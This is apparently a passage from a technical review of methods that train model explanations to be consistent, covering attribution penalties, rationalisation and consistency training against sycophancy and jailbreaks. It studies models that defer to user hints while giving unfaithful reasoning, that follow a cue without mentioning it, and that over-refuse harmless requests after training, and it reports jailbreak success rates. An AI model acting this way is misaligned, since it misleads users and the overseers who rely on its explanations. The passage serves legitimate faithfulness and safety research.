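| Network, λ = 0.75 | 77.9% | 82.5% | 79.0% |

At λ = 0.5, accuracy fell by between 0.1 and 1.7 points. Accuracy also depended on the mixture of terms in the explanation loss. When the loss used only the correlation between scores, accuracy on California Housing fell to 80.3%, below that of the linear model.

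PEAR evidently changed the model as well as the trained explanations. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so its explanations can't change systematically unless those outputs do. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the networks became closer to linear. That alone doesn't explain the better agreement, because weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, made the networks similarly linear without improving agreement.

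Two methods can agree on an explanation even when it is unstable. For example, both might rank the acting first in our film review, but rank the plot first when "superb" becomes "excellent".

### Checks that a consistency penalty should pass

#### An attribution method kept out of training

The simplest check is to measure stability with an explanation method that the loss didn't use. If the penalty acts on attention, the test could compare LIME explanations before and after a synonym swap, with enough samples to keep the noise low. FAR partly passes this check because its benefit extended to other attribution methods, though unevenly.

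The explanation method used to check a model should differ as much as possible from the one used to train it. In image experiments, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* used plain gradients to train models to focus on the relevant part of a picture. Two other gradient methods showed similar improvements, but LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image showed smaller and less consistent ones. Testing with only gradient methods would have made the training look more successful.

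#### Deleting the selected words

A second check is to delete words and see whether the prediction changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) set out the two standard versions in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Sufficiency measures how much the predicted label's probability falls when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when the rationale is removed, so higher is better.

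Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a review praises the acting twice and the plot once, and a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 when its input includes praise for both, 0.80 with only the praise for the acting, and 0.70 with only the praise for the plot.

| Rationale | Probability from rationale only | Probability from the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
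|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mention of the acting, and the plot | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Both mentions of the acting | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The upper rationale scores better on sufficiency and the lower one on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation is meant to show about the model. Someone who uses a consistency penalty wants to claim that the prediction depends on the same words before and after an edit. Comprehensiveness fits that claim better, because several different rationales may each be sufficient. The test should delete the selected words from both the original and edited text and compare the effect with that of deleting random words.

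Deletion also produces broken sentences, which may make a classifier behave erratically. This matters when only one of the models being compared has trained on incomplete text. The training of Atanasova and colleagues' penalised model included masked documents throughout, while the baseline's included none, so the penalised model might do better on a deletion test just because it was trained on similar text.

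#### Planting evidence

The most direct check is to add a cue to the data so the experimenter knows what the model could be using. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained models to name the garment. It added a misleading cue: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. The cue matched the garment in 50 to 95% of the training images but was random in the main test.

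Losses that pulled the attributions towards the garment raised the share of attribution falling on it by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training the model on images that showed only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it improved the attributions less. The researchers chose each loss's weight using accuracy on this same test, so the accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated.

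They also showed the models only the garment or only the cue. In one case, with a corner square that matched 95% of the time, a combination of losses did make the model rely less on the square. But the attributions moved towards the garment more than the model's behaviour did, and became less faithful. An explanation loss can therefore change what a model relies on while making the change look larger than it is.

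Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features in their data by adding random ones. Training with PEAR mostly made explanations less likely to rank a random feature in the top five. On California Housing, however, the share of SHAP explanations that ranked one there rose from 8.7% to 20.4%, and four of the other five methods also got slightly worse. Explanation methods can therefore agree more with each other while their explanations get worse.

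Testing a consistency penalty on text requires two interchangeable planted cues, because a model that always relied on a single cue, such as "Tuesday", would be perfectly stable. Suppose the positive training reviews mention either "Tuesday" or "matinee", and the test reviews mention both. After a synonym swap elsewhere in the review, the model could switch from one cue to the other without changing its prediction. Replacing each cue with a neutral word would show which one the prediction depends on.

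| | Cue in the explanation, before → after the swap | Cue that the prediction depends on, before → after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Tuesday → matinee | Tuesday → matinee |
| Penalty changed the decision process | Tuesday → Tuesday | Tuesday → Tuesday |
| Penalty changed only the explanation | Tuesday → Tuesday | Tuesday → matinee |

The penalty would be equally low in the last two rows. In the bottom row, the penalty has replaced an unstable but accurate explanation with a stable but false one.

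### Losses that control what the model reads

One reply to the objection is to leave attributions out of the loss and instead change the text the model receives. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) trained classifiers on human-marked rationales as well as full texts. They kept the explanation method out of the loss to avoid teaching the model "how to tweak the explainer". For a small BERT variant that detects hate speech, the match between LIME explanations and human rationales improved by 1.1 points, while accuracy fell by 0.8 points from 84.8%.

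Sufficiency also improved considerably, but this was not an independent check because the training had rewarded correct predictions from rationales alone. Comprehensiveness fell slightly. At test time the classifier still reads the full text and can use words outside the rationale. In the image experiments, training on the garment alone worked less well against the tint, because the tint covered the garment too.

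A strict selector-predictor model, like the one Lei and colleagues introduced, gives the predictor only the selected words at test time as well as in training. If a consistency penalty makes the selector choose "acting is superb" both before and after an edit elsewhere in the review, the predictor receives the same words both times. A penalty that changes the explanation therefore also changes the predictor's input. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) states the usual conclusion, that this design ensures a faithful explanation.

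That conclusion covers the predictor but not the selector, which reads the whole text. The selector can predict the label itself and pass the predictor only a code for it, as in Zheng and colleagues' example. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives another example, in which the code is a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. According to *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023), Jacovi and Goldberg have argued that any selector that can represent the label well internally can cause this kind of failure.

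Accuracy doesn't show whether a selector is passing the label to the predictor in code. *FR* (2022) deliberately skewed a selector towards such a code, to different degrees, on beer reviews. With the mildest skew, accuracy was 87.2% and the rationales' F1 against human rationales was 43.9. With the strongest, accuracy was 87.6% but rationale F1 was only 8.8. Sharing one encoder between the selector and the predictor raised F1 under the strongest skew to 51.0, with an accuracy of 84.8%.

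A consistency penalty doesn't detect such codes either, because the selector can switch from basing its decision on the acting to basing it on the plot and still pass on the same comma. The original objection therefore also applies within the selector.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) counters such codes with a second predictor that receives only the unselected words. Training penalises the selector if this predictor can still predict the label. A selector that passes on only a comma gets a high penalty, because the second predictor can use "superb" and "gripping". To avoid the penalty, the selector has to include all the important evidence. This might also make rationales more stable, since a selector that must include both the acting and the plot can't switch between them. Repeating Zheng and colleagues' synonym test with and without the second predictor would show whether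 it does.

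## Fine-tuning language models to explain related questions consistently

A large language model can explain an answer in sentences instead of highlighting words. Its explanation may contain a general rule that also applies to other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, both answers are correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about how the model decides.

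The classifier penalties compared the explanations of two similar inputs. That comparison doesn't suit free text, because a good explanation of why eagles fly should differ from a good explanation of why penguins don't. For free text, researchers have measured several other kinds of agreement.

| Kind of agreement | What has to match | How it could fail for "Can eagles fly?" |
|---|---|---|
| Across inputs | The explanation of one answer and the answers to related questions | The model explains that all birds can fly, then answers no for penguins |
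| With its own prediction | The explanation and the answer it accompanies | The model answers yes but explains that eagles are heavy |
| With the cause | The explanation and whatever produced the answer | The model memorised that eagles fly and never used a rule about birds |

Training for one kind of agreement doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a model's answers may always fit the rule it gives about birds, but that explanation is still false if the model memorised each answer.

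### Predicting related answers from an explanation

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured agreement across inputs with a score called simulation precision. A language model reads an explanation and generates related questions. People decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one. The score is

**precision = matching answers / related questions for which the explanation implies an answer**

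Suppose the explanation is "all birds can fly" and the related questions are whether sparrows, robins, penguins, ostriches and bats can fly. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so that question doesn't count. If the model answers yes for sparrows and robins and no for penguins and ostriches, the precision is 2/4, or 50%.

The people judging the explanation use their own knowledge to fill in missing facts, such as that penguins are birds. A model that wrongly classed penguins as mammals could answer "no" without breaking its own rule, but its answer would still count as a mismatch in the score.

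On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

Chen and colleagues tested their precision score by making a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They also found almost no correlation between precision and how convincing people found an explanation (0.01). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its other answers easier to predict.

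High precision doesn't prove that the explanation was useful, because an observer might have guessed the model's answers without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures how much the explanation improves those guesses. A predictor guesses the model's answer to a new question, first knowing only the original question and answer, then with the explanation as well. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the instructions also warn the predictor not to simply predict the correct answer, because the model makes mistakes.

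By this stricter standard, explanations from recent models contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes, which would, for example, raise accuracy from 70% to 80%.

### Training on sets of related questions

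Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to make explanations agree better across inputs in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*. They gave a language model a question and an explained answer, and had it generate related questions with answers and explanations that agreed with the first. They then fine-tuned a model on these synthetic examples. For the eagle question, consistent explanations might be that eagles fly because they have large wings for their weight, and that penguins don't because their wings are small and stiff.

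This training needs no penalty term. The model learns to reproduce each example, and the consistency comes entirely from how the examples were chosen. Li, Hu and colleagues used edited copies in a similar way to train their rationale tagger.

Consistency rose by 10.0% on the four question-answering datasets used for fine-tuning and by 4.5% on seven others. These are relative gains, so a 10% gain would raise a score of 70% to 77%. The gain on unseen datasets suggests that part of what the model learned was general, though it was less than half as large as the gain on the fine-tuning datasets.

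A model can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. For example, a model that explains that all birds can fly could become consistent by wrongly answering that penguins can fly. It could also explain that eagles can fly "because they are able to", which is compatible with any answer about other animals. A selector that gives every sentence the same score is consistent in the same uninformative way. An evaluation therefore has to report answer accuracy and how many related questions each explanation covers, along with consistency.

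Chen and colleagues proposed a second score, generality, which measures how varied the covered questions are. Generality was unrelated to precision, so neither score can replace the other.

Whether the answers or the explanations should change depends on the purpose. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that can change both to match each other, or change one while holding the other fixed. Someone who wants to understand an existing model should change only the explanations, since changing the answers would produce a different model. Changing only the behaviour is appropriate when the goal is to make a model follow its stated principles. A single consistency score can't show whether the answers, the explanations or both changed.

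### Does an explanation support its own prediction?

An explanation can fail even when a model is asked only one question. GPT-4 explained that a hotel review was truthful because it used a lot of positive language, and gave the same reason when asked to explain why the review was deceptive. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation can't support both a prediction and its opposite. They call their measure prediction-explanation consistency, or PEX.

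The measure uses weight of evidence, which is how far a piece of information shifts the odds between two possibilities. For a prediction a and its opposite, the score is

**log odds of a, given the review and the explanation − log odds of a, given the review alone**

Suppose a model gives "truthful" a probability of 80% from the review alone. The odds are 4 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 1.39. If the explanation raises the probability to 97%, the log odds become 3.48 and the score is the difference, +2.09. If it lowers the probability to 60%, the score is −0.98, even though the model would still predict "truthful". Zhao and Daumé call explanations above 2 consistent and those below 0 inconsistent.

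Mistral, Llama-2 and Yi-1.5 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were first fine-tuned to predict whether hotel and product reviews were fake, reaching an F1 of 93 to 94% on validation data. Their explanations were inconsistent in 85.6% of cases for Mistral, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 61.7% for Yi-1.5.

These percentages probably overstate the problem. The models had learned to classify reviews without explanations, so adding any text could make them less certain. If unfamiliar text lowers a model's confidence from 99.9% to 97%, the score is −3.4 whatever the text means. For Mistral on hotel reviews, even the best of the explanations sampled for each training review averaged −2.1. Scoring an irrelevant paragraph would show how much of the shortfall comes from the format.

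The wording of the prompt also matters. Zhao and Daumé compared rankings of the same explanations under three prompt formats and describe the scores as relatively robust. But for Mistral, the rank correlation between two formats was only 0.21 to 0.33. At a correlation of 0.27, two formats would put about 64% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

### Preferring the more consistent explanation

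To improve the scores, Zhao and Daumé used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make one more likely and the other less likely. They sampled 80 explanations for each review and its predicted label, ranked them by PEX score, and paired top-ranked explanations with bottom-ranked ones. The training changed only how the model explains the labels, which came from the earlier fine-tuned model.

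The faithfulness test used a student model, which learned from 10 or 20 reviews labelled by the original model, with or without the original model's explanations. The student then predicted the original model's labels for new reviews without seeing any explanations. More faithful explanations should help the student learn how the original model decides.

| | PEX score, before → after DPO | Student F1, labels only | Student F1, explanations before DPO | Student F1, explanations after DPO |
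|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Mistral | −5.6 → −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Hotels, Llama-2 | −3.9 → 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Hotels, Yi-1.5 | 1.3 → 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Products, Mistral | −6.5 → −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Products, Llama-2 | −4.4 → −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Products, Yi-1.5 | −1.7 → 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

The PEX score rose in every row, but three of the six averages stayed below zero and only two exceeded 2. Zhao and Daumé report improvements of 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages are misleading for a score that can be negative or close to zero. The 292.3% improvement is a rise of 3.8 points from 1.3, while the largest rise, 6.6 points, was for Llama-2 on hotel reviews.

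Repeating the verdict can also raise an explanation's score. In a printed example, the explanation written before training uses the word "truthful" only in passing and scores −2.7. The one written after training begins "The review is truthful for the following reasons" and scores 2.0. Some of that gain may come from the opening words, which give no reason. Removing every mention of the label before scoring would test this.

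Student F1 was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher with explanations written after the training than with those written before it, which is the better evidence that the explanations improved. But the gains don't follow the PEX scores. The largest gain, for Yi-1.5 on product reviews, came with the smallest rise in PEX.

Better explanations might also help the student without revealing how the original model decides. The original model was right about 94% of the time, so a student that learns to recognise fake reviews will usually match it. A list of typical signs of a fake review would therefore help even if the original model relied on something else, such as punctuation. Reviews that the original model misclassified would make a better test, because knowing the correct answer wouldn't help the student match the model on them.

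PEX therefore measures whether an explanation agrees with the prediction it explains, and the student test gives indirect evidence about the cause. Neither measures whether the explanation of one review fits the label of a related review.

### Using the same words for the answer and the explanation

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) scored how much each input word influenced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and the explanation it wrote afterwards, then measured the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. For each question, they sampled five explanations and used DPO to train the model to favour the one with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest.

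Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters raised the average correlation under LIME on commonsense questions from 0.18 to 0.21, while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.7%. Most of the gain remained when the original model gave the answers and the fine-tuned model only explained them, which produced a correlation of 0.20. The explanations could therefore improve without any change to the answers.

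Some of the reported percentages again make small changes look large. On science questions, the average for the worst of five explanations rose by a reported 92.6%, but it went from −0.019 to 0.018. Both values mean almost no relationship between the lists.

Accuracy also fell further on some unfamiliar questions than on the training datasets. After the same model was trained on commonsense questions, its accuracy on another dataset fell from 81.3% to 77.7%. The drop is about ten questions in a test set of roughly 280, so it may be chance, but it weakens the claim that the method does not reduce accuracy.

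Models trained with LIME attributions improved mainly under LIME, and those trained with integrated gradients mainly under integrated gradients. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance. They reject the idea that the model exploited quirks of one method, because cosine similarity improved even though the training used only rank correlation. But both scores are computed from the same attributions, so cosine similarity isn't an independent check.

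This measure also doesn't account for what the explanation means. In the paper's example, the word "NLP" in the question strongly influences both the answer and the explanation. The explanation could score well even if it gave a different reason, as long as "NLP" had prompted the model to write it. Admoni and colleagues therefore measure agreement between an explanation and its answer, using attributions to estimate what caused each.

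The training method made a large difference. When the researchers trained the same model only to imitate the best explanations, without showing it the worst, the average correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.11. Explanation-consistency fine-tuning also works by imitation, but it targets agreement across inputs, which it did improve. Imitation's failure to improve one kind of agreement therefore doesn't show that it fails for others.

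### A consistency loss on the rationale's internal representation

A loss can also act on the model's internal representation of the rationale instead of its wording. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained models on texts that contain a problem, a rationale and a short claim. A program called a verifier supplies the correct claim, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid. The training loss is

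**text loss + λ₁ · claim loss + λ₂ · consistency loss**

The text loss trains the model to predict the next word, and the claim loss trains it to state the right claim. The consistency loss is the error of an added classifier, which averages the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers inside the network) over the words of the rationale and predicts the verifier's result from that average. Unlike the penalties on classifiers, this loss does not compare two inputs.

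If the added classifier succeeds, the result can be decoded from the rationale's hidden states. Ananthula and Kumarappan tested whether this makes the written rationale faithful, using artificial sentences, mathematical proofs, positions in the board game Go, computer code, and claims from FEVER.

#### Proofs with contradictory rationales

The proof experiment has the clearest controls. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,000 examples they generated from six theorem templates. Each example contained a theorem, a proposed proof and a one-sentence rationale. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, determined whether each proof was valid.

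One control left out the consistency loss. Another trained the added classifier on random labels, and a third averaged hidden states from the wrong part of the text. The researchers also made test examples in which the proof and the rationale disagreed, such as a valid proof with a rationale explaining why the proof is invalid.

| Training | Result decodable | Model's written claim correct | In conflicts, classifier follows the rationale | In conflicts, classifier follows the proof |
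|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency loss | 51.0% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Random labels | 41.0% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Wrong part of the text | 52.0% | 54.0% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Loss on the rationale | 100% | 64.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Loss on the proof | 100% | 91.5% | 1.0% | 100% |

The controls show that the added classifier needed both the right labels and the right part of the text. But even when the classifier predicted the result perfectly from the rationale, the model's written claim was correct only 64% of the time. Information can therefore be present in the hidden states without reliably affecting what the model writes.

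The perfect score also doesn't show that the model checked the proof, because the researchers supplied rationales whose wording usually reveals the answer. For example, a sentence stating that a proof uses the wrong lemma reveals that Lean rejected it. When the rationale contradicted the proof, the classifier followed the rationale.

The Go experiment may have a similar problem. The added classifier predicted which of ten ranges contained a Go program's estimate of a player's chance of winning. It was right 81.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% without the consistency loss and 16.0% with random labels. However, according to the appendix, the commentary came from templates that included the chance of winning, although another passage describes it as real expert commentary. If it did come from templates, the classifier may only have recovered a number already in the text.

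#### Correct labels beside the wrong explanation

In the code experiment, the model received a short function and had to state facts about it, such as how its running time grows with input length, and write an explanation. For a function that sorts a list, the model correctly labelled the running time as proportional to n², but in its explanation it wrote "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a running time proportional to n.

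The added classifier predicted 12 such facts from the explanation's hidden states with an average accuracy of 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the consistency loss. With random labels, a fairer comparison, accuracy was 56.2%, probably because the classifier learned which labels were common. But in a controlled run, the written explanations gave the correct running time in only about 18% of the cases reviewed.

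A label can become readable in this way because the hidden state for a word contains more than the word's meaning. When a language model processes "sum", it can also copy information from earlier code into the hidden state. Suppose one number in that state represents "sum" and another represents "running time n²". The added classifier can read the second number, while the part of the network that chooses the next word uses the first. The consistency loss is then close to zero even though the explanation the reader sees is false.

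Ananthula and Kumarappan raised the weight of the consistency loss from 1 to 10,000 without improving the explanations. The classifier reached perfect accuracy within the first pass through the data, which left almost no error for the weight to multiply. They argue that the consistency loss cannot affect the wording of the explanations. It could do so indirectly, because both losses train the same network, but it doesn't reward correct words over incorrect ones.

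The experiment also has a serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges. The text loss trained the model on explanations that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong code, so a model that learned this task perfectly would describe the wrong algorithm. The result shows only that the consistency loss didn't overcome misleading training data. Repeating the experiment with explanations that match the code would settle whether the model's explanations stay unfaithful when the data is sound.

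#### Evidence that arrives before the claim

On FEVER, a small model learned to judge whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or gives too little information. The added classifier's accuracy was 99.0% when it used the hidden states of the whole text and 44.0% when it used only those of the evidence. The researchers interpret the higher figure as a sign that the classifier relied on the wording of the claim.

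Their own test suggests otherwise. When they kept the claim and replaced only the evidence, the classifier that used the whole text changed its prediction to fit the new evidence 98.2% of the time. A simpler explanation for the low score for evidence alone is that the evidence comes before the claim and these models process text from left to right. The hidden states for the evidence therefore can't contain any information about the claim, which the classifier needs to judge whether the evidence supports it.

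### Testing what caused the answer

Ananthula and Kumarappan used the artificial sentences to test directly whether the claim depends on the rationale. They took two texts with different correct claims and copied the rationale's hidden states from one into the other. If the claim depends on the rationale, it should change to match the copied one. With the consistency loss, the claim changed this way in 73 to 89% of cases, depending on the version, compared with 31% without it. All versions stated the correct claim on ordinary inputs, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

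This result shows that a consistency loss can change how a model reaches its claim, at least in a two-layer network with eight possible answers. However, the result concerns the hidden states and doesn't show whether the words of the rationale describe the cause.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses such interventions to train the explanations themselves. In one task, a model completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace part of the model's internal processing with the corresponding part from a sentence about Rome and record whether the answer changes. They then train a model to predict the outcome. Trained models did better than untrained ones, which mostly guessed, and Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting the effects on Qwen3-8B. These explanations answer narrow questions, but each can be checked against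 a measured effect.

Training targets are easier to produce from attributions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used attributions to construct one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful, then trained models to generate such explanations. Faithfulness improved on every classification task tested, and there were signs of improvement on unseen tasks and in longer explanations. However, the attribution method may misidentify the cause of a prediction, in which case the model is trained on a wrong explanation.

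A model can improve on one test without becoming easier to predict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using two Qwen models before and after training. Five other language models tried to predict how the Qwen models would respond to altered prompts. The explanations written before training didn't help them. Those written after training helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

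## Training language models to ignore misleading cues

Suppose someone asks a language model which planet is hotter, (A) Mercury or (B) Venus. The model explains that Venus's thick atmosphere traps heat and correctly answers B. Another user asks the same question but adds "I think it's A". This time the model explains that Mercury is closer to the Sun and answers A. The user's hint changed the answer, but the model's explanation doesn't mention the hint.

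A cue, such as a hint, is text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. Researchers call the habit of deferring to a user's opinion sycophancy. Consistency training tries to make the model treat a question with a cue, x′, as it treats the same question without the cue, x. The target is the model's own behaviour on x, so the training needs no answer key. The methods differ mainly in which part of that behaviour the model has to reproduce.

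### Copying the whole clean response

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT). The original model first answers the clean question. Training then minimises

**−log p(y | x′)**

Here y is the recorded response, and p(y | x′) is the probability that the model gives it after reading the question with the cue. In the example, y is "Venus's thick atmosphere traps heat, so the answer is B". Training makes each of these words more likely when the user has suggested A.

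Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000 cued questions paired with clean responses, half of which included step-by-step reasoning. The user's suggestion pointed to a random option, so it was sometimes right. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. They also trained a control model on clean questions with clean responses to measure how much of any change came from further fine-tuning alone.

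The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of texts, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
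| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT removed most of the effect of suggested answers, a drop of 20 points, even though the test questions came from different datasets than the training questions. It reduced the effect of other cues by an average of 16 points. The control's reductions were about a third as large (7 and 5 points). Arguments for a wrong answer still misled the model, perhaps because they give it flawed reasoning to copy as well as an answer.

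After BCT, accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, no more than in the control, where it fell to 61.1%. But on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. BCT may therefore also make a model ignore text it should use.

Chua and colleagues also read the reasoning on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses, the cue had produced reasoning that logically supported the wrong answer, like the remark about Mercury's distance from the Sun. BCT lowered this to 15.1%.

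### Matching internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed comparing the model's internal processing instead of its words. Their Activation Consistency Training (ACT) minimises the average, over layers and word positions, of

**‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²**

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a word at one layer of the model being trained, and h₀ is the corresponding list in the original model, which stays fixed. In the example, the words "which planet is hotter" should produce the same numbers with and without the hint.

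The loss covers only the longest ending that the two prompts share, because training on every position went badly. This ending includes the whole question if the hint comes before it, but may be little more than the marker that closes the prompt if the hint comes last.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed the cued prompt. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

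They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode switched off. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the suggested wrong answer, followed by its accuracy on clean MMLU questions. The margins of error are about one point either way.

| | Avoided: before | Avoided: BCT | Avoided: ACT | MMLU: before | MMLU: BCT | MMLU: ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
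| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

On the Gemma models, both methods raised avoidance by 10 to 15 points with little loss of accuracy, except for ACT on the smallest model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT raised avoidance by three points, while ACT's gain was within the margin of error and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

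#### Jailbreaks and refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse. In this experiment, the clean prompt was the direct request, and the model learned to refuse the disguised version too. Irpan and colleagues also tested whether the models still answered harmless requests that look harmful.

| | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
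|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

BCT prevented far more jailbreaks than ACT, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse many more harmless requests. The two sets of harmless requests are small (86 and 105 items), but a fall from 98.1% to 73.1% in the share answered is far too large to be chance. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix this, but they did not try it.

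BCT may also reduce general ability. After BCT on jailbreaks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.4% on MMLU, about five points below the untrained model's score in the sycophancy experiment. Irpan and colleagues don't compare the two scores, and the test conditions may have differed.

### Matching only how often the model follows the cue

A recorded clean response can't mention the hint, because the model wrote it without seeing one. BCT therefore discourages any mention of the hint, even in a response that follows it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can learn to follow the hint without mentioning it, which they call obfuscation.

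Their alternative, Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT), compares only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The model answers each version of the question many times, and a simple check records whether each response picks the hinted answer. Every response to the cued version then receives the reward

**−(p(x′) − p_ref) · (T − p(x′))**

T is 1 if the response picks the hinted answer and 0 otherwise. p(x′) is the share of responses that pick the hinted answer when the prompt contains the hint, and p_ref is the share that pick it when the prompt doesn't contain the hint.

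Suppose 40 of 100 responses pick Mercury with the hint and 5 of 100 pick it without the hint. A response that picks Mercury gets a reward of −(0.40 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21. A response that picks Venus gets −(0.40 − 0.05) × (0 − 0.40) = +0.14. The table shows how the rewards change as training lowers the rate of picking Mercury with the hint.

| Picks Mercury with the hint | Picks Mercury without it | Reward for Mercury | Reward for Venus |
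|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| 10% | 5% | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 2% | 5% | +0.029 | −0.001 |

In the last row, the model avoids Mercury more than it would without the hint, so the reward now favours Mercury. The training algorithm normally rescales the rewards for each question, so their signs and relative sizes matter more than their absolute values.

"You suggested Mercury, so A" and "Mercury is closer to the Sun, so A" both get −0.21, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning.

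### Do models still mention the cue?

Imran and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which they told to reason step by step, and GPT OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that reasons by default. In training, they used one cue, a short argument for a wrong answer, presented as someone else's. They tested the models on that cue and five others: a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact about one option, a planted earlier answer, examples with wrong answers, and a black square that had marked the right answer in the examples. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark.

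For each question, they compared one response given with the cue and one given without it. They counted a switch when only the response given with the cue picked the hinted answer. They then measured how often the response mentioned the cue when there was a switch.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, trained cue | Fell with both, more with BCT | Fell with both, more with BCT |
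| Switches, average of other cues | Fell about equally with both | Fell only with RMCT |
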